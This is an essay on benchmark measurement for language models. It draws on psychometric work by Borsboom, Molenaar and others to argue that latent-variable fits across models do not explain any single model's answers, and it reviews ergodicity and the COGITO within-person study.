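# Individual-level and population-level causal claims in measuring the capabilities of language models

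## Test scores, latent variables and trained language models

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers and researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Psychologists have scored people on tests for more than a century, and psychometrics, the branch of statistics that grew out of this work, studies what conclusions the scores support. Its standard models explain why people's scores differ and why people who score high on one test tend to score high on others, but they do not describe how any one person arrives at an answer.

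*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, to illustrate the parts of a benchmark: a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short free-response word problems) and a metric (exact match with the right answer). Suppose that model A gets 90 per cent of the problems right and model B gets 80 per cent, and that one of A's right answers concerns the price of some pencils. One could claim that A scored higher than B because A reasons better. This claim is about a difference between the two models, and it is false if they reason equally well. One could also claim that A's reasoning ability produced the answer about the pencils, but that claim is about A alone, and its truth doesn't depend on anything about B.

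Ordinary talk about intelligence doesn't distinguish individual-level from population-level causal claims. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) starts from the remark that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. The remark implies that an unobserved attribute helped cause one man's behaviour, but the usual evidence for such attributes comes from the scores of many people at a single point in time.

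Some uses of a benchmark do not require assuming that it measures an ability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats models as test takers and benchmark data instances as test items, so a score is an average of errors over items. That average estimates the expected error on new items if the benchmark items are independent of the model (it did not train on them), are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. Under those conditions, A's ten-point lead supports a forecast that A will also lead on new problems of the same kind. The claim that A reasons better goes beyond that forecast, and Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any such further inference needs assumptions that the score does not supply. A latent variable model is one way to state those assumptions.

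### The common factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on a variety of mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed a single common cause, general intelligence. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity of this kind, which a researcher posits to explain why several scores vary together. The common factor model, in its simplest form, is

X_j = λ_j θ + e_j

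Here X_j is an examinee's score on test j minus the average across all examinees, and θ is the examinee's position on the latent variable. The factor loading λ_j is how much the score should change per unit of θ. The residual e_j consists of measurement error and the effects of any causes that affect only test j. Each examinee has its own θ and residuals, but the loadings are the same for all examinees.

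Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with θ and the scores measured in standard deviations. A model one standard deviation above average on θ should score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations above average on the three benchmarks. If the residuals are unrelated to θ and to one another, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, write the same result for any number of tests as Σ = λψλ′ + Θ. Here Σ contains the variances and covariances of the scores, λ the loadings, ψ the variance of the latent variable and Θ the variances of the residuals.

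A single-factor model can be refuted when there are four or more tests. Under the model, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are equal, since each is the product of the four loadings, λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. If the products differ by more than sampling error would explain, that is evidence against a single factor. A general factor is a single latent variable on which nearly all the tests in a set load positively.

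Scores on single questions are usually either right or wrong, so a straight line fits them poorly. Item response theory instead uses an item response function, a curve that gives the probability of a right answer at each position on the latent variable. In the 2003 article, John, who is two standard deviations below the average in intelligence, has a probability of .70 of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly, and his sister Jane, who is one standard deviation above it, has a probability of .99. The .70 could describe John himself or the share of people at his level who would answer correctly, and the curve is consistent with both. In the Rasch model, one of the simplest of these models, the curve is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))), where θ is the examinee's position on the latent variable and b is the difficulty of the item. An examinee whose θ equals b has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly,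 and one whose θ is one unit higher has a chance of about 73 per cent.

Both kinds of model usually rest on local independence: among examinees with the same θ, success on one item is statistically unrelated to success on another. In a collection of language models that is half weak and half strong, a weak model might get each of two items right 20 per cent of the time and a strong one 80 per cent. Under local independence, weak models get both items right 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and strong models 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), which averages to 34 per cent across the collection. Each item has an overall success rate of 50 per cent, so if the items were unrelated across the collection, both would be answered correctly only 25 per cent of the time. The association between them comes entirely from mixing the two halves. Because θ is unobserved, researchers can't group real examinees by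 it, so they test the assumption indirectly, through the patterns it implies in the observed scores. Two items copied from the same web page into some models' training data could violate the assumption, because those models would tend to get both right whatever their θ.

A model that passes such tests may still describe nothing real. Borsboom and his co-authors cite Wood's 1978 demonstration that the outcomes of people's coin tosses, treated as item responses, fit the Rasch model perfectly. They also cite proofs that a model with n continuous factors yields the same means, variances and covariances as a model that sorts people into n + 1 types. Those statistics therefore can't distinguish the five factors of personality psychology from six types of person.

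Some psychometricians conclude that a factor is only a summary of shared variance. Van Bork and colleagues explain that, on this descriptive reading, the arrow from intelligence to an IQ score means "is part of", just as boys are part of the set of people. Van Bork and colleagues argue for a causal reading wherever a researcher has reason to expect a common cause and wants to measure it, because a summary cannot explain the correlations it summarises. The 2003 article makes a related point about error. Anyone who ranks A above B on θ admits that the ranking might be mistaken, which is possible only if there is a true order. This seems right about what users of latent variable models are committed to, but it gives no evidence that the commitment is true in any particular case.

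Many benchmark averages require no such commitment. The 2003 article contrasts dominance, which is assumed to cause people to agree with certain questionnaire items, with socioeconomic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises a person's status, but no one assumes that the status caused the pay rise. A leaderboard average of separate benchmarks has the same structure as socioeconomic status. A higher score on one benchmark raises the average by arithmetic, so the average cannot have caused the higher score.

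### When a test measures an ability

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, turned the causal reading into a definition. Under their view, called test realism, a test is a valid measure of an attribute if (a) the attribute exists and (b) differences in it cause differences in the test results. For GSM8K, condition (a) requires that multi-step mathematical reasoning exist as something language models can have in different amounts, and condition (b) requires that differences in it cause differences in the score. If B lost its ten points because it wrote correct answers in a form that the exact-match rule rejected, the gap between A and B did not come from reasoning, even if reasoning exists and both models have it. This is a practical risk, since Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats,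 which can themselves be hard for models.

Condition (b) concerns variation, and the paper that proposes it denies that a cause of differences among people must also operate inside each of them. It does conclude that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, rather than the attribute's correlations with other attributes.

Two older accounts of validity have weaker requirements. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the nomological account in 1955. In it, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs, and a test is valid if its correlations match that network. In the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity is a property of the interpretation and use of a score, and depends on how well evidence and argument support them.

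Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends the nomological account for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers whether interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside a model, could locate the attribute, but thinks its results so far mostly concern narrow behaviours such as recalling facts about Paris or doing addition. A realist, he argues, would need robust mappings from internal structures to the whole pattern of behaviour that people call reasoning. He adds that a rich network is easier to build for models than for human volunteers, because a researcher can readily give one model a great many benchmarks.

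But his doubt is about how much evidence exists, which more experiments could change. The network he prefers also leaves the pencils unexplained, because a reasoning score could correlate with every other score exactly as theory predicts without showing what produced a single answer. Most benchmark papers fall short of both standards. Of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, 53.4 per cent offered evidence of validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

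### The language model as an examinee

A trained language model consists largely of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts and that stay constant while the model answers. The text it receives is the prompt. As the model processes a prompt, it computes further numbers, called activations, which depend on both the weights and the text. It then gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a decoding rule picks one. The rule may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again. The same prompt should give the same answer each time if the rule always takes the most probable token, apart from the effects of small numerical differences in the hardware, but the answer may vary if the rule draws at random.

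The weights come from a training run, a single course of training from start to finish. Developers often save copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints. The seed fixes the run's random starting conditions, such as the initial weights and the order of the training text. Two runs that differ only in their seeds finish with different weights and possibly different scores.

For language models, an examinee, or individual, is one fixed set of weights with a fixed prompt and decoding set-up. The fixed prompt consists of the instructions and worked examples around each question, while the question itself changes from item to item. The definition includes the prompt because small changes in wording can change a model's answers, as Bean and colleagues note. People rarely face the same question in several phrasings, so human testing has had less need to settle whether someone given a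 rephrased test counts as the same examinee.

One could reasonably choose a larger unit, and the choice moves the line between the two kinds of difference.

| Taken as the individual | A difference within it | A difference between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights with a fixed prompt and decoding set-up | Two answers to the same question on separate tries | Scores of two models, of two checkpoints, or of one set of weights under two prompts |
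| A whole training run | Scores at an early and a late checkpoint | Final scores of two runs with different seeds |
| A model family, such as one developer's small and large versions | Scores of the small and the large version | Average scores of two developers' families |
| A system with tools, such as a model with a calculator and web search | Answers to one question after two different search results | Scores of the same weights with and without the calculator |

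A rise in score from an early checkpoint to a late one is growth in a single individual if the individual is the training run, but a difference between two individuals if each set of weights counts as one. Both descriptions are valid, but a correlation computed over checkpoints supports different conclusions under each. If the model used a calculator for the arithmetic in the pencil problem, an experiment on the weights reaches only part of what produced the answer. Ten models from a family trained on much the same text count as ten examinees under the narrow definition, but they provide less independent information about language models in general than ten unrelated models would.

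### Interventions

Researchers cannot always tell rival causal accounts apart by recording scores alone. Van Bork and colleagues give an example with three variables. In the first account, A affects B and B affects C. In the second, B affects both A and C. Every possible table of correlations supports the two accounts equally. If an experimenter changes B and A changes in response, that is evidence for the second account, because B affects A only in that account.

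An intervention sets a variable from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the usual notation, do(X = x), for setting X to x. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an experimenter sets X to x in every case. In Van Bork and colleagues' example, P(A | do(B = b)) varies with b under the second account and stays at P(A) under the first.

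The two probabilities can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a model faces 100 easy and 100 hard problems and writes out its working on 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. On easy problems it is right 95 per cent of the time with working and 90 per cent without. On hard problems it is right 50 per cent of the time with working and 30 per cent without. Someone who compares the answers with and without working will find that 59 per cent are right with it and 78 per cent without, and may conclude that working does harm. Suppose an experimenter then requires working on every problem, and afterwards forbids it on every problem, while the success rates for each kind of problem stay the same. The model now gets 72.5 per cent right with working and 60 per cent without. Working helps, but the first comparison suggested otherwise because the model had written out its working mostly on the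 hard problems, which it was more likely to get wrong either way.

The claim about the pencils is of this second sort. It implies that if someone changed only whatever does the reasoning in A, the probability of the right answer would change. Researchers can set A's prompt, weights and activations. They do not yet know which operation do(θ = 1) refers to, because θ comes from comparing many models and has no established location in any of them. Van Bork and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with people. A large amount of alcohol would probably lower someone's score on an IQ test, but intelligence can be observed only through the answers, so the experimenter could not tell whether the alcohol had affected intelligence or had affected the answers directly. The same ambiguity arises when an experimenter damages part of a language model and its GSM8K score falls.

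## What a model of score differences says about one individual

Suppose John has a .70 probability of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. This probability can describe either John himself or the people at his level. Holland (1990) discussed both readings in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, and Borsboom and colleagues (2003) start from them in their argument about what we can learn about one person from latent variable models.

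On the stochastic subject reading, John himself has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly. If he could attempt the item many times, with no memory of earlier tries, he would get it right about 70 per cent of the time. On the repeated sampling reading, chance enters only when a researcher randomly draws someone from the people at John's level of intelligence. Of those people, 70 per cent are certain to answer correctly and 30 per cent are certain to fail, and John belongs to one of these two groups.

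Suppose that 100 language models share the same θ and that the item response function gives each a .70 probability of solving some item. Under the stochastic subject reading, each model solves the item on about 70 of 100 tries. Under the repeated sampling reading, 70 of the models solve it every time and 30 never do. A benchmark that records one answer per model would show about 70 right answers in either case. When the decoding rule always takes the most probable token, a model's answer stays essentially the same from one try to the next, so the stochastic subject reading can't be right. When the rule draws tokens at random, either reading could be true, and so could a mixture in which half the models have a probability of .9 and the other half .5.

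### Local homogeneity

People often move from the population to the individual by assuming local homogeneity, which means the measurement model fitted across examinees also holds for each one. For John's item, it means that everyone at his level has a personal probability of .70. If so, about 70 per cent of the people at his level will answer correctly. But a 70 per cent success rate does not imply that each person has a probability of .70, and Ellis and van den Wollenberg (1993) point out in *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models* that ordinary latent trait models do not imply local homogeneity.

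Ellis and van den Wollenberg's model combines local homogeneity with three other assumptions: there is a single latent variable, the items are locally independent, and the chance of a right answer never falls as θ rises. These three can hold without local homogeneity. Suppose that each of the 100 language models gives fixed answers to two items. Forty-nine models solve both, 21 solve only the first, 21 solve only the second, and 9 solve neither. Each item has a success rate of .70, and the share of models that solve both is .70 × .70 = .49, so the items are locally independent. If groups of models with a higher θ have higher success rates and the same kind of independence, the other two assumptions also hold. But local homogeneity fails, because each model's own chance of solving an item is 0 or 1 rather than .70.

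Ellis and van den Wollenberg also proved that local homogeneity is equivalent to subpopulation invariance, which means that the same measurement model holds in every subgroup of examinees. In the example, 42 models solve exactly one item. Within this subgroup, the success rate on each item is .50, and every model that solves one item fails the other. Under local homogeneity and the other three assumptions, no subgroup could show such a negative association.

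Borsboom and colleagues call local homogeneity untestable in people, because a direct test would need independent repetitions, with something like brainwashing between them to erase memories of earlier tries. That seems slightly too strong. If one developer's language models solved an item more often than other models with the same θ, that would be evidence against local homogeneity, though no number of passed checks could establish it for every subgroup. A direct test is also more feasible for a language model than for a person, because researchers can ask the model the same question repeatedly, starting from the same state each time.

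### Why one examinee's position cannot explain its answers

Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences between populations in their position on the latent variable cause differences in their expected answers. They check this claim against John Stuart Mill's conditions for causation. Differences in position and differences in expected answers occur together, the difference in position comes first (if the latent variable is real), and expected answers do not differ without a difference in position. But they caution that researchers usually cannot identify a latent variable apart from the answers it is supposed to explain, so the explanation risks being circular.

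They reject the further claim that John's position causes his answers. A cause has to covary with its effect, but the standard measurement model gives John the same position throughout the test. In their words, "a constant cannot be a cause." Language model A likewise has the same θ when it solves the pencil problem and when it fails a harder one, so its θ can't account for the difference between those two answers.

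One could reply that something can be a cause without actually varying. Someone strikes a match once and a house burns down, and we call the match the cause because the house would not have burned otherwise. Similarly, one could say that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that this sentence only looks like a claim about Einstein. Saying "if Einstein had had John's level of intelligence" makes it more definite, but then it expresses the conclusion that Einstein scored higher than John because he is more intelligent. We would also agree that Einstein would have failed every item if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly, but we agree because we know how humans differ from fruit flies, which tells us nothing about the structure of Einstein's intellect. The counterfactual that the measurement model supports is about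 sampling, namely that the score would have been lower if the researcher had drawn a less intelligent person in place of Einstein.

Applying a claim about the population to Einstein himself commits the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole is also true of its parts. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit, Cervone and Hood, 2009) illustrates this with genetics. If genetic differences cause 80 per cent of the variance in height in a population, it doesn't follow that a person who is two metres tall owes 80 per cent of that height to genes. If an epidemic killed everyone else, the survivor would be just as tall, but there would be no variance left and so no heritability. Similarly, a general factor that accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in scores across language models need not have produced 80 per cent of model A's right answers.

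This argument is about what the measurement model contains. Borsboom and colleagues allow that intelligence, understood in some other way, might act as a cause within a person. But they claim that a thousand successful replications of the general intelligence model across people would not establish that it does. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputes this separation of the individual and population levels.

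By contrast, it seems reasonable to say that Einstein could have reached the upper shelves of the library if he had been taller. Height is defined by an operation, roughly laying lengths end to end, that does not depend on how people differ. We also know how to make Einstein taller, for example by giving him platform shoes, and he can then reach as far as a taller person standing in his place. Height therefore has the same effect within one person as it has between people. Intelligence might turn out to be similar, but the measurement model does not assume this, and nobody yet knows what intervention would change θ in the way that platform shoes change height.

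Borsboom and colleagues also describe what might happen when Einstein answers an IQ item, without referring to intelligence. He has to supply the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the item, holds it in working memory and retrieves the concept of addition from long-term memory. After trying a few hypotheses, he realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, and perhaps remembers that this is the Fibonacci series. He writes 13, and a typist records a 1 for a correct answer.

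That omission alone is weak evidence. Someone could describe how a car climbs a hill in terms of fuel, pistons and wheels without mentioning engine power, and a more powerful engine would still have made the car faster. Intelligence may similarly be shorthand for a set of processes. Borsboom and colleagues consider this reply, and their answer is more persuasive than the number series. They argue that a given position on the latent variable doesn't stand for the same process in everyone. John and his equally intelligent nephew Peter may fail the same item for different reasons, John because he has trouble remembering series of patterns and Peter because he has trouble imagining rotations. Temperature can serve as shorthand because the same process produces every thermometer reading. If "intelligence" means whatever process led to the answer, it is trivially true that intelligence caused the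 answer.

The same could be true of language models. One model might solve the pencil problem by multiplying, and another with the same θ might reproduce an answer from its training text. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) make a similar point about people in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. They say that Spearman's theory of the general factor is meant to explain why IQ items correlate positively, but it does not explain why John got a particular item right.

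Researchers have not always distinguished causal claims about individuals from causal claims about populations. Borsboom and colleagues (2009) quote Arthur Jensen, a prominent researcher on general intelligence, who wrote in 1998 that the general factor is not a mental process and reflects only part of the differences among individuals. But in interviews published in 2002, he described a person's general factor as a cause of that person's later success at work.

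### Molenaar's simulations

The psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues used simulations to show that a factor model can fit well across people without holding for any of them.

Borsboom and his co-authors describe a 1997 simulation in which every person had a different factor structure. Each person's scores over time depended on between one and four factors, and factor loadings and error variances also differed from person to person. When the researchers fitted a factor model to the differences between these people, a single factor was enough. That model was wrong about most of the people, because they had more than one factor. It was also wrong about the people who did have one factor, because their loadings and error variances did not match the fitted ones.

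In another simulation, from 1999, Molenaar calculated two sets of factor scores for each person, one from the model fitted across people and one from the person's own series of scores. The correlations between the two sets were low, and some were negative, so a person's position on the between-person factor was a poor guide to their position on the factors that governed their own scores. Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade (2003), in *The Relationship between the Structure of Interindividual and Intraindividual Variability*, simulated the kind of factor analysis used in behaviour genetics and again obtained results unrelated to the structure of variation within each subject.

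The two analyses can give different results because they use different parts of the data. A person's scores vary around that person's own average. An analysis of one person over time normally uses only the departures from that average, while an analysis across people also uses the differences among the averages. If the averages differ a lot, and mostly along one dimension, one factor can fit well across people whatever the departures look like. Conversely, Hamaker and colleagues showed in 2007 that even when the same one-factor model describes everyone's changes over time, the structure between people can be arbitrarily complex, depending on their averages.

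The simulations show that a good fit across people doesn't guarantee a similar structure within them. They don't show how often real people, or real language models, are this heterogeneous. Finding that out requires measuring the same individuals repeatedly. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf that did find substantial discrepancies between the structure across people and the structure within them for the five personality factors.

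### When results carry over to the individual

Borsboom and his 2009 co-authors also describe when the two levels would match. Local homogeneity is necessary but not sufficient. The averages must also satisfy measurement invariance, which means that individuals may differ in their average scores only because they differ in their average positions on the latent variable. If both conditions hold, they expect the number of factors and the loadings to be the same for the individual as for the population, though they present part of this as a conjecture.

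The average and variance of the latent variable could still differ between the individual and population levels. For all of the population-level results to apply to individuals, the system would have to be ergodic, meaning that variation within one individual over time has the same structure as variation between individuals. Each individual's statistical properties would have to be constant over time, and the same laws of change would have to apply to everyone. If 20 per cent of people had an IQ score above 115, each person would have to score above 115 on 20 per cent of occasions. This is absurd for IQ and equally implausible for benchmark scores. If model A reliably gets 90 per cent on a benchmark and model B reliably gets 80 per cent, the system is not ergodic. Measurement invariance and local homogeneity might still hold, but someone would have to check them for the specific models and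 tests.

Population data can still help researchers learn about individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from differences among people. They think researchers should use a theory to connect the two levels. A sufficiently precise theory predicts patterns both between and within individuals, so either kind of data can count against it. This seems right, but smoking is an easier case than intelligence because a given person can start or stop smoking, much as Einstein can put on the shoes. Arguing this way from benchmark scores would require a theory that specifies a process inside a language model and predicts the correlations among scores from that process.

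### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues use the possible relations between the levels to classify psychological constructs, the attributes that psychologists posit to explain behaviour.

A construct is locally homogeneous if the same latent variable explains both differences between people and changes within each person. Arousal is a possible example, because a person's arousal may change over time along the same dimension on which people differ from each other at a single moment. If so, researchers can test hypotheses about processes inside individuals with data on differences between them.

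A locally heterogeneous construct has different structures within different people, though it can still have a clear structure between people. Attitude researchers disagree about whether positive and negative feelings are two ends of one scale or the products of two fairly independent mechanisms, and both sides tend to assume that the answer is the same for everyone. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that some people may have one scale and others two. If so, a single model fitted across people would be a poor test of either view.

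A locally irrelevant construct explains differences between people but not variation within any one person. One would expect this of a highly stable trait, such as extraversion as the five-factor model of personality describes it. If someone's extraversion hardly changes, their repeated scores will differ mostly because of error, and the changes will have no common factor. However, Borkenau and Ostendorf's data seem to contradict this for the five factors. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that a locally irrelevant latent variable, if it is real, is an emergent property of the population that individual members don't have. It would still have to arise from processes inside those individuals. Borsboom and colleagues admit that psychologists can't yet say with enough certainty which of the three classes intelligence or the personality traits belong to.

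Researchers usually estimate θ as a single, unchanging number for a language model whose weights, prompt and decoding rule are fixed. It therefore fits the description of a locally irrelevant construct, even if differences in θ explain differences between models very well. If the individual is a whole training run, θ can change between checkpoints, and researchers can then ask whether the construct is homogeneous or heterogeneous.

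Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, explain why a mismatch between levels is a particular problem for latent variables. People who take part in more social activities might give more compliments, even though each of them gives fewer during a socially busy week. This would be surprising, but we would still know what a compliment is. With a factor, however, the between-person analysis helps define the construct, so if no matching factor exists within a person, it is unclear what attributing the construct to that person would mean.

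### A worked example

Borsboom and Haslbeck mention typing as a case in which the relation between speed and errors has opposite signs at the two levels. If an experimenter forces people to type faster, they make more errors. But people who type faster generally make fewer errors than others, because better typists are both faster and more accurate.

A numerical example shows how this could happen with language models. Suppose each model in a large collection has an average arithmetic ability of c + a and an average reading ability of c + b. Across the models, c has a variance of 4, a and b each have a variance of 1, and all three are independent. Each ability then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The covariance of the two abilities is 4, because c is the only part they share. The correlation between the two abilities across models is therefore 4/5 = 0.8.

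Suppose the individual is one set of weights, tested under many different prompts. Its c stays the same. Suppose also that its arithmetic ability departs from its average by u + w, and its reading ability by v − w, where u, v and w vary independently across prompts and each have a variance of 0.5. Here w can represent the share of worked examples in the prompt that are about arithmetic, since a larger share helps arithmetic and leaves less room for examples that would help reading. The terms u and v represent features of the prompt that affect only arithmetic and only reading, respectively. Each departure has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and their covariance is −0.5, so the correlation between the two abilities within this model is −0.5.

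Even if every model in the collection had this negative correlation, a researcher who tested each model only once, under a random prompt, would find a positive correlation across models and no sign of the trade-off within each one. The covariance would be 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and each variance would be 5 + 1 = 6, so the correlation would be 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

The correlation of 0.8 can be used to predict which models are good at reading. If a model's average arithmetic ability is one point above the collection's average, its average reading ability should be about 0.8 points above the collection's. Because of how the example was set up, differences in c also cause 80 per cent of the variance in each ability across models. The correlation alone would not establish this, since it could also be 0.8 if arithmetic ability contributed directly to reading ability.

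The relevant number for predicting the effect of changing one model's prompt is −0.5. Among these prompts, those that raise the model's arithmetic by one point lower its reading by half a point on average. If an experimenter assigned the prompts, this supports the causal claim that switching among them moves the two abilities in opposite directions on average. It does not support the claim that better arithmetic itself makes reading worse, because the effect on reading depends on how the experimenter improves the arithmetic.

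| Change made to one model | Effect on arithmetic | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Raise u by 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise w by 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Raise c by 1, if c + a and c + b also describe what changes would do inside the model | +1 | +1 |

Neither correlation tests whether raising c in a model would raise both abilities. Since c never changed within any model, the data would look the same even if no change to a trained model could raise both abilities together. To test this, an experimenter would need to find a way to change c in one model, then measure both abilities again.

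## Ability structure within and between people

To find out whether real abilities show the mismatch in Molenaar's simulations, researchers need many scores from the same people on the same tasks, and a way to analyse each person separately.

### P-technique

In 1952 the psychologist Raymond Cattell pictured psychological data as a box whose three dimensions are persons, variables (such as test scores) and occasions. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) uses this box to explain two kinds of factor analysis. In R-technique, a researcher examines how scores vary together across persons on one occasion. This is the ordinary analysis behind the general factor of intelligence. In P-technique, the researcher examines how one person's scores vary together across occasions.

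With a single factor, the P-technique model of one person is

X_jt = a_j + λ_j θ_t + e_jt

This is the common factor model with days in place of examinees. Here a_j is the person's own average on test j, and θ_t is the person's position on the factor on day t. The loadings λ_j are this person's and may differ from someone else's. If John does well on all his tests on some days and badly on all of them on others, P-technique will yield a general factor from his scores. Because θ now varies from day to day, the objection that a constant cannot be a cause does not apply to it.

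P-technique treats days as independent, but *The validity of the Cattel-Horn-Carroll model on the intraindividual approach* (Gomes, de Araújo and colleagues, 2014) points out that a person's earlier answers usually influence later ones. Molenaar introduced dynamic factor analysis in 1985 to include such influences. However, when Molenaar and Nesselroade later simulated scores that depended on earlier days, in *The recoverability of P-technique factor analysis*, P-technique still recovered the parameters accurately. The dependence still makes uncertainty harder to judge, because 100 related days usually carry less information about a correlation than 100 unrelated ones.

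### The conditions for ergodicity

R-technique and P-technique are certain to give the same results only if the process is ergodic. For normally distributed scores, Molenaar states the two conditions for ergodicity as follows.

- **Stationarity over time.** Each person's average stays constant, there are no cycles, and the relation between two occasions depends only on how far apart they are.
- **Homogeneity across persons.** Everyone follows the same model, with the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same correlations among factors.

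Learning violates stationarity because a person's average rises over time. Homogeneity also requires that people have equal averages. In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) give the example of people whose anxiety all falls by the same amount after a drink. The process is still not ergodic if they differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are.

Molenaar concludes that when either condition fails, the results of the two techniques have no lawful relation. This seems too strong as a prediction of what happens in practice, since the two structures could still be similar.

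### The COGITO study

The largest comparison for cognitive abilities comes from the COGITO study in Berlin. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) analysed the scores of 101 adults aged 20 to 31, who each completed about 100 daily sessions over roughly six months. They wanted to measure how far the within-person and between-person structures diverged, and did not expect ergodicity because people improve with practice.

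The analysis used nine tasks, three for each of three abilities. For perceptual speed, participants judged as quickly as possible whether two strings of digits, two strings of letters or two objects were identical. For episodic memory, they recalled lists of words, numbers paired with nouns, and the positions of objects in a grid. For working memory, they held information in mind and changed it, for example by remembering four digits while adding to and subtracting from them.

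The researchers set the presentation times of the memory tasks separately for each participant to avoid making them too easy or too hard. This could have distorted the comparison, because people working at different speeds are in effect taking different tests. But everyone also completed the tasks at every speed before and after the daily sessions. The researchers could therefore calculate the correlations across all 101 people at each participant's speeds, and compare them with the correlations across that participant's days.

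They measured the difference between two correlation matrices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how much information one loses by describing data from one distribution with another. For two matrices A and B covering K tasks, the symmetrical version is

D = Tr(AB⁻¹ + BA⁻¹) − 2K

where Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Identical matrices have a divergence of 0. If two tasks correlate at 0.5 in one matrix and at 0 in the other, D is about 0.67.

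The average divergence between a participant's daily structure and the matching between-person structure was 5.90. If the daily scores had come from the between-person structure, sampling error alone would have produced an average of 0.85. Schmiedek and colleagues also simulated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each participant. None of the intervals included 0.85, and even the participant closest to the between-person structure had an interval of 1.93 to 4.03. Participants' structures also differed from one another, with an average divergence of 6.84.

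The researchers removed the general factor from the between-person matrix by setting the correlations between abilities to zero and keeping those within each ability. The altered matrix diverged from the original by only 0.80. When they instead made the three abilities perfectly correlated, the divergence was 11.36. Losing the general factor would therefore explain only a small part of the 5.90, so the daily structures must also differ in other ways. One participant, whose divergence of 5.95 was close to average, had higher correlations between speed and working memory tasks across days than the group had across people, but lower correlations among the episodic memory tasks.

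The figure of 0.85 is probably somewhat too low for the original scores. The simulation behind it drew 101 independent rows, whereas an improving person's scores resemble those of the days before. With less independent information, chance alone would produce larger divergences. Trends in the scores therefore affect both the size of the gap and its interpretation.

### Removing trends

Suppose that a participant's scores on two tasks each rise steadily by 6 points over 100 sessions, with unrelated day-to-day fluctuations that each have a standard deviation of 1. The shared rise adds a variance of about 3 to each task and the fluctuations add 1, so the two tasks correlate at about 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. P-technique would find a strong common factor, even though scoring above the trend on one task does not predict scoring above it on the other. Any two quantities that both grow steadily over the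 same period will tend to correlate in this way.

Schmiedek and colleagues removed trends from each participant's scores on each task by subtracting a smoothed version of the scores. The smoothed value for a session was an average of the scores around it, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of three sessions. The differences showed how far each day's score lay above or below the participant's level around that time.

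| | Between people | Within people, original scores | Within people, trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the between-person structure | | 5.90 | 5.67 |
| Average divergence among participants | | 6.84 | 3.01 |
| Sum of loadings on the first eigenvector (maximum 3) | 2.93 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
| Loading of working memory on the general factor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loading of episodic memory on the general factor | .54 | .71 | .82 |
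| Loading of perceptual speed on the general factor | .27 | .55 | −.06 |

Removing the trends made participants more similar to each other, so much of the difference among them had come from how they changed over the months. But their individual structures were hardly any closer to the between-person structure, so practice doesn't seem to explain why the within-person and between-person structures differ.

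The first eigenvector of a correlation matrix gives the weights for the combination of tasks that captures the most variance. The squares of these weights add up to one, so nine equal weights would each be 1/3 and sum to 3. The between-person sum of 2.93 means that all nine tasks contributed almost equally, as expected with a general factor. The within-person sum fell from 2.08 to 1.06 after trends were removed, so the remaining weights were very uneven or some were negative. Much of what had looked like a general factor within people was therefore shared change over weeks and months. The sum doesn't show how much variance the combination explains.

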